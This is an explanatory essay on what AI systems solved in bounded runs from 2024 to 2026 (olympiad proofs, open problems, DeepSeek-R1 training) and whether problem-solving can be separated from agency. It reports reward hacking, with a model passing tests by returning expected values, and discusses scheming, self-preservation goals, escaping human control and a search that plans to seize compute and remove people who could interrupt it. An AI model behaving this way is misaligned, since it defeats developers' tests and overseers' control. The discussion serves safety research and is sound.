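# What AI systems solved in bounded runs, 2024 to 2026, and what it shows about problem-solving and agency

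## Bounded runs, reasoning models and agency: the basic terms

Between 2024 and 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems moved from contest mathematics for school students to research problems that had been open for decades. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's two exam sessions of four and a half hours each. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results on open problems. The company reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, which is sold to the public.

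In both cases people posed the problems, the system worked on them for a matter of hours, and the work ended with an answer. Results like these bear on the old question in AI theory of whether a system can be very good at solving problems without being an agent, meaning something that chooses its own goals, holds them over time and acts on the world to reach them. The separation claim is that it can. Whether the results support this claim depends on how the systems work and on what "agent" would mean for such systems.

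### How a reasoning model works

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its developers first train it on a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To write any text, including a proof, the network takes in everything written so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

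A reasoning model goes through a further stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which it makes attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more probable. For mathematics and programming, a simple program can often assign the reward by comparing a final answer with the known one or running the code on test cases. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this by its standard name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and notes that it does not need the human feedback that an earlier method relied on.

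The leading American companies publish little about their own training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a good deal, and DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the procedure for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At each training step the developers took 32 questions and had the model write 16 separate responses to each. A response earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for keeping its reasoning and its answer in the places marked out for them. Nothing in the reward touched the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then compared each response with the other fifteen to the same question:

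A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the reward of one response and A is its "advantage". Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't push the probabilities in either direction, so the method needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time. To keep training stable, the method caps how much a single update can gain by changing a response's probability and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which the developers renewed every 400 steps.

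Over 10,400 such steps, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Later models score much higher. During training, the model's responses grew longer and longer without any instruction to do so, and it began to check earlier steps and start again from a different angle. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. DeepSeek-AI said it had not used a second neural network as the judge for these tasks because, in large-scale training, a model tends to find outputs that such a judge scores highly but that do not do what the developers wanted. This failure is known as reward hacking.

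Each trial in this training had a set question, a maximum length (32,768 tokens at first, 65,536 later), an answer and a score. The score for one question did not depend on how the model handled any other. The training therefore rewarded success within a run and did not directly reward any aim that outlasts the run, though this does not rule out such an aim arising.

Not all reinforcement learning now depends on answers that a simple program can check. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the researchers who built OpenAI's olympiad model credited their result partly to progress on "hard-to-verify" tasks such as full written proofs, but they did not disclose the technique.

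A trained model's weights usually stay fixed while it is in use. Apart from the weights, the model can use only the text in its context window, which is the stretch of tokens the network can take in at once. This text includes the problem, the instructions, the reasoning so far and any results from tools. When the run ends, the window empties. The next run starts with the same weights and no trace of the previous run, unless a person or program puts the old text back.

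Within the window, more reasoning generally produces better answers, up to a point. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while solving a problem, as opposed to during training. A system can use more of it by extending its chain of reasoning, or by running several chains in parallel and then comparing or combining them. DeepSeek's model scored 86.7% instead of 77.9% on the same examination when the developers took a vote among several answers to each question, without changing the model's weights. Luong and Lockhart describe the olympiad version of Gemini as also exploring several possible solutions in parallel before settling on one.

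The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes test-time compute scaling as widespread among developers. In the Sequoia Capital interview, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown pointed out that this slows testing, because a model that reasons about a problem for a month also takes a month to test.

### What a scaffold adds

A language model on its own turns text into more text. It cannot run a program, open a file or start itself again. A scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, does these things. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to run a calculation. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the context window, and the model continues from there. The scaffold also provides memory by saving notes or partial results to a file and including some of them in a later call.

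The scaffold also controls how often to call the model and how many copies to run. It may stop after one answer or keep calling the model until a score passes a threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes a run in which 64 subagents, copies of a model working on parts of one task, produced a proof of a conjecture in graph theory in just under an hour.

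The question "how much of an agent is this model?" is therefore often badly posed, because the same weights can be used to answer exam questions without tools or to drive a system that keeps files and works for days. Training methods also overlap. OpenAI's Jerry Tworek said in The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer tasks* that the reinforcement learning system behind the olympiad model had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. How long a system runs, what it stores and what it can act on depend on the model, scaffold and people together, so one has to examine them as a whole.

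### Bounded episodes and persistent objectives

A bounded episode, or bounded run, starts from a given task, has a limit on time or computation, and ends with an output, after which the system pursues nothing further. A clear example is the test that Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, built from open problems in mathematics. Epoch chose the set of problems in advance, applied a fixed, disclosed limit to every attempt, and reported all the results.

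A persistent objective is a goal that someone or something holds across many runs and that decides what to attempt next. A person can hold it instead of the AI system. Brown told Sequoia Capital about a Stanford mathematics professor who wrote to him after each new reasoning model to ask whether it could solve a particular hard problem. Each time, Brown entered the problem and sent back the output, and the professor found it wrong. The olympiad model did not solve the problem either, but it recognised that it had not. The professor and his correspondence kept the objective going for about a year, through several generations of models, while every run began from nothing.

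The length of a run does not by itself determine whether a system has a persistent objective. A month-long run on one assigned theorem would still be a bounded episode. A program that calls a model for one minute a day, gives it the previous day's notes and lets it pick the next step towards a standing aim would have a persistent objective, though it would compute for only about six hours a year. Developers are working towards systems of the second sort, or at least towards much longer runs. In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI researchers describe an "automated researcher" that can work alone on problems for long stretches. Whether such a system has a persistent objective depends on who sets its next problem.

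A bounded run can still be strongly directed at a goal. The prompt behind most of the October 2026 results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), included the instruction "Even if the problem is 'open,' the intention is that you should resolve it". The Decoder reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's remark on the graph-theory proof that a person would probably have tried the natural approach, seen it fail and given up, while the AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". Discouragement may not apply to an AI at all. But the search he describes continued through failure towards a fixed end, which is goal-directed by any ordinary standard, and it took less than an hour.

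In the case of OpenAI's olympiad model, such persistence ended with the run. The team used a lot of computation on the sixth and hardest problem of 2025, and the model finally returned "no answer". It made no plan to come back to the problem, and any further attempt would have been the team's decision.

### Agency in parts, and five questions

The word "agency" has no single agreed meaning. Here it is a matter of degree and has three parts: choosing one's own goals, holding them over time, and acting on the world to reach them. A system can easily have some of these parts without the others. A thermostat holds one goal for years and acts on a room, but it did not choose the goal. A model working on a proof makes many choices, such as which lemma to try and when to abandon an approach, but they all serve a problem it was given. Choosing the means to a given end is part of solving a problem.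 According to the separation claim, a system can be good at this and still lack the first part of agency, choosing its own goals.

Five questions make it possible to compare very different systems on these points.

1. How long did the run last? At least three clocks are in use, and reports often mix them. Elapsed time is one. The amount of computation is another, since 64 subagents in one hour can do far more work than one. The last is the time that the same task would take a person. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, speaking to Sequoia Capital in 2025, put an olympiad problem at about an hour and a half for a brilliant student and a research breakthrough at about 1,500 hours, and he called the gap between them intimidating. The clocks can drift a long way apart: the October 2026 release covers problems that had defeated experts for decades, at an average cost of a few hours of commercial computing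 per result.

2. What did the system or its users carry over between runs? It may be nothing, or notes in a file, a store of earlier solutions, or changed weights. It may also be a person's memory. The mathematician Ernest Ryu solved a 42-year-old problem in optimization theory with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, according to The Decoder, and he caught the errors and steered the conversation towards the promising directions himself.

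3. Who chose the problem? Brown granted in 2025 that models had become good at solving problems while coming up with them was "still a challenge", though he saw no fundamental barrier. A developer's list, an examination board and a model's own proposal are very different answers to this question, even where the proofs that follow look alike.

4. Who or what judged success? For DeepSeek's training questions a short program was enough. For OpenAI's olympiad proofs three former medallists had to agree. At research level the difficulty grows: OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on ten problems that specialists had set from their own fields, states that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. The judge also affects the system's autonomy. If a program can score an attempt, a scaffold can keep going without anyone present, whereas a system that needs a human verdict has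 to wait for one.

5. What could the system act on? In OpenAI's olympiad test, The Decoder reports, the model had no internet, no code and no external tools, so its only effect on the world was the text that it handed over. Other runs have a computer, a network connection or laboratory equipment within reach. Even a short run can then have consequences that remain after it ends.

These questions measure agency, but the separation claim also requires a measure of how strong the problem-solving was. That depends partly on the attempt count, which is the number of problems or runs the developers tried to get the successes they report. For example, OpenAI's 372 solved problems in October 2026 came from about 4,000 it had put to its system, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). The company did not say which ones had failed.

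## Theoretical arguments for and against separating problem-solving from agency

The separation claim comes in three strengths, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

- **Existence:** some powerful problem-solvers are not persistent agents. One well-documented case would be enough to establish this.
- **Sufficiency:** solvers of this kind are enough for the most valuable work, such as scientific research, so nobody needs to build persistent agents to get the benefits.
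- **Stability:** the separation lasts as tasks get longer and developers compete. This is a forecast about people and markets as much as about machines.

### Tools, services and a scientist without goals

Holden Karnofsky, who worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the idea of "tool AI" in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his 2012 assessment of that charity. The Singularity Institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It expected an AGI to have a utility function, a measure of how good each outcome is, and to reshape the world to maximize it. Karnofsky objected that existing software mostly doesn't work like that.

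Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. A tool then reports the result, with the likely effects of A and the other actions that score well, while an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can have the program report A instead of executing it. Such a program has no instruction to maximize P in the world, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick its user.

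He also answered three objections. Some people thought that an AI able to improve itself must be an agent, but he replied that the process could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. Others worried that a tool would take dangerous actions to gather data. He replied that his tool takes D as fixed, and if more data would help, it can output a description of what to collect, and a person can decide whether to collect it. The last objection was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied only that the remedy would then be security measures against launching unsafe agents, so his case for stability is much weaker than the one for existence.

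Karnofsky's picture of a tool only partly fits a reasoning model. In a route planner, programmers can read off the list of options and their scores. A reasoning model has no such list, because any comparison of options is spread across its weights. Programmers can still separate answering from acting in the scaffold outside the model, but this doesn't give them the transparent view of the AI's reasoning that Karnofsky counted among the main benefits of a tool.

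Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based his argument on how people produce AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence had typically treated AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He outlined an alternative in his slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. In this account, AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, which Drexler calls providing services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it and thereby improve AI technology. Eventually, AI services would cover every human task, including the development of new services. Agents would be one class of product. *Comprehensive AI Services*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Drexler's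 view that they are not "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already objected to plans of this sort in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the writer Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Bostrom argued that a modern economy has too many tasks for special-purpose software to cover, and that some of them would change before the software was ready. Covering them would take software that can learn new tasks and discover tasks that need doing, which is general intelligence. Drexler's reply is in effect that automated development of services is general intelligence, and no single agent has to possess it. This works if people can divide the development of new services into bounded tasks, each with a specification and an end. It is less clear who or what would direct the whole programme, and if that turns out to be the hard part, the sufficiency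 claim fails.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that current training methods can produce agents with goals that no operator specified, such as self-preservation. They propose building a non-agentic "Scientist AI" instead. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions. Both would represent their uncertainty explicitly, to reduce the risk of overconfident predictions. Researchers could use the system to speed up science. They could also use it as a guardrail against agents that others build despite the risks, so the proposal does not depend on the stability claim.

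A follow-up by Fornasiere, Richardson, Bengio and colleagues (2026) divides agency into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Their organisation, LawZero, describes a design in *The Scientist AI* that limits affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence as far as possible. One component generates ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. When the interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether the approach was more consistent with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he was partly to blame because he had emphasised predictors without hidden goals when presenting it. Such a predictor is the core of a system, and people could still build an agent around it.

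### Competition and the uses of action

Gwern's essay argues that agents will beat tools twice over, because they get more done and because they become more intelligent.

The economic half rests on Amdahl's law. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times as fast. In high-frequency trading, a human who accounts for half the delay limits the firm to doubling its speed, which Gwern calls "a crippling disadvantage". The limit matters more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 3 hours to write a proof and a referee takes 27 hours to check it. Making the AI ten times as fast cuts the total only from 30 hours to 27.3, and any large saving after that has to come from the referee's time.

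People may also stop being useful as supervisors. In "advanced chess", where human players work with chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick. Customers also usually want the result itself, just as a driver would rather be at the destination than have excellent directions to it.

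This argument is strong against having a person approve every step, but weaker against having people choose the problems. A program that checks proofs can replace the referee in the example above without giving the solver any objective of its own. Choosing problems need not be a bottleneck either, since people can do it in bulk, as OpenAI did when it gave its system about 4,000 problems.

In the other half of the essay, Gwern argues that agents are more intelligent than tools. An agent can do whatever a tool can do by restricting itself to giving answers, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern presents this as a trivial proof, provided the agent has enough data to learn when actions don't help. The proof shows only that agents are no worse, so Gwern also collects cases in which a system gains from choosing which parts of an input to examine, how long to keep computing,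 which examples to train on, or which experiment to run next. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. It went from professional to superhuman level only when it played against itself and could explore positions that never appeared in those games.

Most of these choices concern only the means to a given end and don't require a system to reach beyond its context window, so they don't count against the separation claim. Much of Gwern's evidence is compatible with the existence claim, and a reasoning model in a bounded run already has several of the advantages on the list. But a system has to act on the world to choose experiments and collect new data. A mathematician can make a lot of progress without doing either, unlike a biologist. If Gwern is right, agents should have a much larger advantage in biology than in mathematics, and we could infer little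 about the sufficiency claim from success in mathematics alone.

### Whether finding the plan is the dangerous part

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) locate the danger earlier than Gwern does. In *The Road to Wanting*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why evolution keeps producing animals that behave as if they wanted things. They begin with a thermostat, which keeps a house within a narrow temperature range but cannot predict or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater forever.

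The next step up is a digger wasp. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched one drag a cricket to her burrow and go inside to inspect it. Meanwhile, he moved the cricket a few inches. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. This second wasp's behaviour looks purposeful because she reached the same end by a new route when the old one failed. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare a driver who has memorized a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. The second driver can plan a way between any two points, and so copes with far more situations. Such a planner needs a model of the world that it can update, a way to evaluate outcomes, and a way to search for plans that lead to good ones. As selection builds up this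 machinery, behaviour becomes more "wantlike".

On this account, most of the steering happens in the search. A system that can find a plan to overcome many obstacles has already dealt with them, and executing the plan adds little. Similarly, in passages from Bostrom in Gwern's essay, a sufficiently powerful search for a solution might turn up a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Karnofsky's tool would print this plan instead of carrying it out, which matters as long as the reader understands what the plan would do. But the essay also cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a downside that matters to people, or show the plan in the most attractive light.

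Soares had made a related argument in a 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. AI systems at the time were poor at long projects and did not seem to want much, and he took these to be two aspects of the same thing. He used "want" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A system that can't recover from surprises will not finish a long project, and one that always recovers and returns to the same target wants that target by this definition.

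The definition leaves open where the target comes from. Animals got their targets from natural selection, which rewarded their ancestors for surviving and reproducing over whole lifetimes. A solver gets its target from a prompt, and its training may reward one answer at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the same website, that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, so they can't make them docile just by wanting to. They cite Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of 2025 that sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values directly, although neither users nor developers wanted this. This is good evidence that training can give an AI a target other than the intended one. But the target was still to pass the test at hand, so the case doesn't show an aim that outlasted the task.

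### Goals within an episode and beyond it

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines "scheming", in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. Scheming requires a beyond-episode goal, meaning that the model cares about what happens after the episode ends. Carlsmith defines the episode as the span of time over which training actively pressures the model to optimize. A model can have a strong goal within this span and be indifferent to everything after it.

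Much of the dispute about tools and agents confuses goals within an episode with goals that extend beyond it. Defenders of separation observe that the system pursues nothing after a run ends, which suggests that it has no goal beyond the episode. Critics observe that the system searches hard and gets round obstacles during the run, which shows a goal within the episode. Both observations can be correct about the same run, and neither settles how safe the system is. Carlsmith notes that a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode might still fake good behaviour or even try to escape human control to get that reward, especially if the episode is long.

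Carlsmith's "episode" also differs from a bounded run. A run in use ends when the scaffold stops it, whereas the length of his episode depends on how rewards and updates worked during training, so developers can't set it by calling some unit of training an "episode". Carlsmith points to work in which very simple agents learned to optimize across episodes although their training was supposed to make them short-sighted.

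Goals that extend beyond the episode might arise by accident, because goals may not come with a time limit by default. But training penalizes such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a benefit later. Carlsmith thinks these goals are more likely in models that developers deliberately train on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year. His gut estimate was a probability of about 25% that a model would scheme if it was goal-directed, somewhat better than human in ability, trained on varied long-horizon tasks and aware of its own situation. He suggested training on shorter tasks as one way to lower the risk. He also thought that much valuable research, including AI safety research, might not require long-horizon optimization, which is a cautious version of the sufficiency claim.

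Carlsmith's analysis also implies that a model may have a long-term goal in its weights even when the scaffold and its logs show that the system carried no objective from one run to the next. A record of bounded runs can't rule this out, because a scheming model would also give good answers and stop when told to.

### The same solver, called once and called in a loop

Suppose a company's website is slow. An engineer gives a reasoning model the server logs and asks for one change that would bring the loading time under a second. The model works for ten minutes, recommends compressing the images, and the run ends. If the advice fails, the model does nothing more until the engineer asks again.

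Now the engineer puts the same model, with the same weights, inside a short program:

```
goal  = "Bring the loading time under one second."
notes = ""
while loading_time() > 1.0:
    plan   = solver(goal, notes)
    result = execute(plan)
    notes  = notes + plan + result
```

The program measures the loading time, asks the solver for a plan, carries it out, records what happened and starts again if the site is still slow. If compressing the images fails, the next call includes a note of the failure so the solver can suggest something else. The whole system now wants a fast website in Soares's behaviourist sense, yet each call to the solver is still a bounded episode like the first one. The program's first line holds the goal, `notes` holds the memory and `execute` carries out the actions. Ediz Ucar made the general point in a comment on the Alignment Forum that simple scaffolding could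 turn even a perfect question-answerer with no agency into a highly agentic system.

Small edits can make the program more or less agentic. If the engineer replaces `execute(plan)` with a line that displays the plan, the program becomes Karnofsky's tool again. A line before `execute` that blocks any plan with a high estimated chance of harm would be the guardrail that Bengio and his colleagues describe. If the loop never ends and the solver rewrites `goal` on each round, the system starts to choose its own objectives. The solver could even recommend a change that gives it more agency. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for a goal makes the best use of the owner's resources, which include the AI, so the best plan may be to let the AI act.

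How much the loop adds depends on how accurately the judge checks each answer. If each call independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 22 calls is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. When the goal is a shorter loading time, the program can detect success by timing the result. For a mathematical proof, the judge may make mistakes. If it accepts every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones, about 69% of the proofs it accepts are correct at the same 10% success rate. On a harder problem, where each call has a 1% chance of success, the figure falls to 17%. Evolutionary code search, a real example of a solver in a loop, relies on a program that scores each candidate.

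A loop also doesn't guarantee competence at long tasks. If a solver has a 99% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is only 37%. To do better, it has to notice and repair its mistakes, which is the skill that Soares connects with wanting. So a few lines of code can turn almost any solver into an agent, but the agent will be capable only if the solver can already recover from failure. The separation is real in the sense that a single-call solver has no persistent objective, but it does little to stop anyone from adding one.

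### What each side should expect to see

To show that problem-solving can be separated from agency, defenders of separation should be able to point to hard results from runs in which people chose the problem, the budget was limited, nothing carried over from earlier runs, and experts or a proof checker confirmed the answer. If the important results all came from systems that maintained their own objectives for weeks, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that such bounded runs exist, but they say that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. They should therefore expect stronger models, given the same instructions and access, to get around obstacles more often in ways nobody requested. If the rate stayed flat or fell over several generations of models, that would be evidence against their view.

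Testing sufficiency requires comparing two arrangements at equal cost. In one, a model works in separate short runs while people decide what to do next. In the other, the same model has memory, tools and freedom to continue. Drexler's account implies that the performance gap on valuable research should be small once people have divided the work well. Gwern's implies that the gap widens with difficulty, especially where progress needs experiments. If the two arrangements did equally well on a months-long laboratory project, that would count against Gwern's account. A consistently wide gap would refute sufficiency.

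If Gwern is right that the separation is unstable, human approval should disappear first where speed is most valuable, and systems should then take over more of the choice of tasks. The forecast fails if developers who keep people in charge of both approval and task choice stay competitive for years. Drexler's case does not depend on a world without agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of agent-focused concerns is "assumed, not debated". Some changes that look like evidence for Gwern's forecast should count only in part. A developer gives up the separation by letting the system keep choosing its next problem, whereas a system whose human referee has been replaced with a proof checker still works on the problem it was given.

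## Mathematics olympiads sat in natural language

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) comes close to the test that defenders of separation need, because people choose the problems, the time is short and experts judge the answers. Each year, countries enter teams of up to six school students. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and about one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal.

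Contestants at the IMO have to write full proofs, and graders mark the argument, not just the final answer. The organisers also filter out problems that are too similar to known ones, which not every contest does. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, point out that 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination had close analogues online before the event.

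*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reprints Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, which is a good example of the style. The points (a, b) with positive whole-number coordinates and a + b ≤ n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. The contestant must cover these points with n different straight lines. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle. For a given n of at least 3, which numbers of sunny lines are possible?

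A short solution works by shrinking the triangle. The triangle's edge contains 3n − 3 points. A line that does not run along a side meets the edge in at most two points, so n such lines cover at most 2n edge points. When n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so at least one line must run along a side, and that line is not sunny. Removing it and the points on it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points on each side, n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines as before. Repeating this step reduces the problem to n = 3, where there are only six points and a check by hand shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

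### Two gold-level scores in 2025

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five of that year's six problems, for 35 points. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted by Willison, said the model had followed the students' rules, without tools or internet access. The team told Sequoia Capital that it entered the problems at about one in the morning, once they had appeared online after the students' exam. OpenAI hired three former medallists from outside the company to mark the proofs.

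Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for Gemini Deep Think, whose answers were marked by the IMO coordinators who grade the students. DeepMind's system from the previous year had reached silver-medal standard, but it took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. Gemini worked from the ordinary English text within the time limit.

Both systems scored the minimum for gold. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 students scored higher, and five of them got full marks.

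The 2025 scores could reveal little about new abilities, because five problems were within the range of existing systems and the sixth was far beyond it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) used difficulty ratings by the coach of the US team, who gave the five solved problems between 5 and 25 points and the sixth 50, a level he had assigned to only two other IMO problems since 2000. In May, an earlier version of Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest of the same format. Even on Problem 1, the easiest, both systems used paragraphs of algebra to prove a step that takes one sentence if the problem is reduced to a smaller triangle. Epoch AI attributes this to a lack of spatial intuition.

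Epoch AI was more impressed by the reliability. Each system could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. Reliability also matters for the separation claim, because a system in a bounded run gets no feedback after it submits its answer and so has to catch any mistakes during the run.

### Parallel thinking and the training behind it

Both systems tried several approaches at once. Luong and Lockhart call this parallel thinking and add that Gemini could combine possible solutions. OpenAI's Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that his team had also scaled up parallel computation, with "a multi-agent component", but he would not describe the technique.

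DeepSeek's developers could take a vote among numerical answers from parallel attempts, but two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so something has to read and compare them. Combining proof attempts can also achieve more than choosing the best one. On Problem 1, one attempt might find the way to shrink the triangle but fail to solve the six-point case, while another solves that case without showing how to reduce the problem to it. A later call to the model, given both attempts, could write a complete proof. Neither company has made public whether its system did this on any particular problem.

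OpenAI stressed that its methods were general. Jerry Tworek confirmed that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). The core team had three members, and the final push took about two months. Sheryl Hsu, one of the three, told Scientific American that near the end they had increased the model's thinking time from minutes to hours, with surprising gains.

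Google prepared its system more specifically for the IMO. Luong and Lockhart report that the company trained it with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving and other multi-step reasoning data, gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and included general hints on IMO problems in its instructions. They do not specify whether the model could consult the collection during the exam or only learned from it beforehand. This matters for comparisons with human contestants, who may have studied thousands of old solutions but can't bring them into the exam.

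### The problem that neither system solved

In Problem 6, contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that could be placed on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column had exactly one uncovered square. If the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal, each row can be filled with one strip on each side of the gap. The first and last rows need only one strip, so this takes 2 × 2,025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. A cleverer arrangement needs only 2,112. According to Epoch AI, no language model found this number. Proving that no smaller number works is even harder than finding it.

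OpenAI's team could read the model's reasoning as it ran. Brown could not follow the mathematics, but he noticed that the model wrote "good" a lot when it was confident and used many question marks when it wasn't. Hsu recalled that on Problem 6 the model repeatedly wrote "seems hard" and "no progress", and ended with "no answer".

Wei described this to Scientific American as the model knowing what it doesn't know. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier reasoning models gave convincing but wrong proofs when they were stuck, which took up a lot of the reader's time. The IMO doesn't deduct points for a wrong proof, so handing in nothing could not have raised the score, and the refusal seems to result from how the developers built or trained the system. But they did not explain the mechanism. The model may have learned to recognise failure, or another part of the multi-agent system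 may have rejected every candidate proof. The evidence is also thin, consisting only of OpenAI's own account of this problem and of the one the Stanford professor kept sending to Brown.

### A public model that checks its own proofs

Huang and Yang built a system whose workings are public. According to Epoch AI, no model available when the USAMO took place in March 2025 did well on it at first. Public models did not do much better in the first tests on the IMO that July. The Decoder reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned the top score, 13 points of 42, from MathArena, a site that evaluates models on new contest problems. A bronze medal required 19. Each model had generated 32 candidates for every answer and picked the best itself, but the proofs still contained logical errors and invented theorems.

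Huang and Yang took Gemini 2.5 Pro and put it into a fixed loop, without further training and without search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a solution. Its instructions put rigour ahead of the final answer and tell it to report a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
2. It reviews and improves the draft in a new call.
3. A verifier, which is the same model with different instructions, goes through the proof line by line and writes a "bug report". It must not repair anything. It labels each issue as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or as a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete.
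4. An optional further call removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the proof and sends it back to the verifier. The program accepts a proof once it has passed five checks, and rejects it if serious problems keep coming back.

The second step helps because it gives the model more tokens for thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens in one call, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. Huang and Yang found these drafts poor on the whole. With a new call, the program could extend a chain of reasoning beyond what the model could manage in one.

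The five checks guard against a verifier that sometimes misses errors. If each check had an independent 30% chance of missing a given error, all five would miss it only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time. But the same model runs every check and may well miss the same error repeatedly, so the real figure is probably higher. Huang and Yang's impression from using the verifier is that it seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often it does.

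The researchers report that with this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Under MathArena's procedure, the same models had earned 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% of the points. The two procedures did not use equal amounts of computation, since the researchers ran their whole procedure "some number of times" on each problem to get a correct solution. Epoch AI noted in August that nobody had independently verified the researchers' original claim for Gemini.

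Better evidence came from a contest for university students later that summer. MathArena itself ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the system earned 94.5% of the points, enough for third place among 434 human participants. The model alone earned 57.7%, which would have put it 92nd. The problems were released after the code, so the developers could not have tuned the loop to them. A publicly available model evidently already had much of the ability to write correct proofs, and a short program with no aim beyond the current problem was enough to bring it out.

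### The quarrel over marks and announcements

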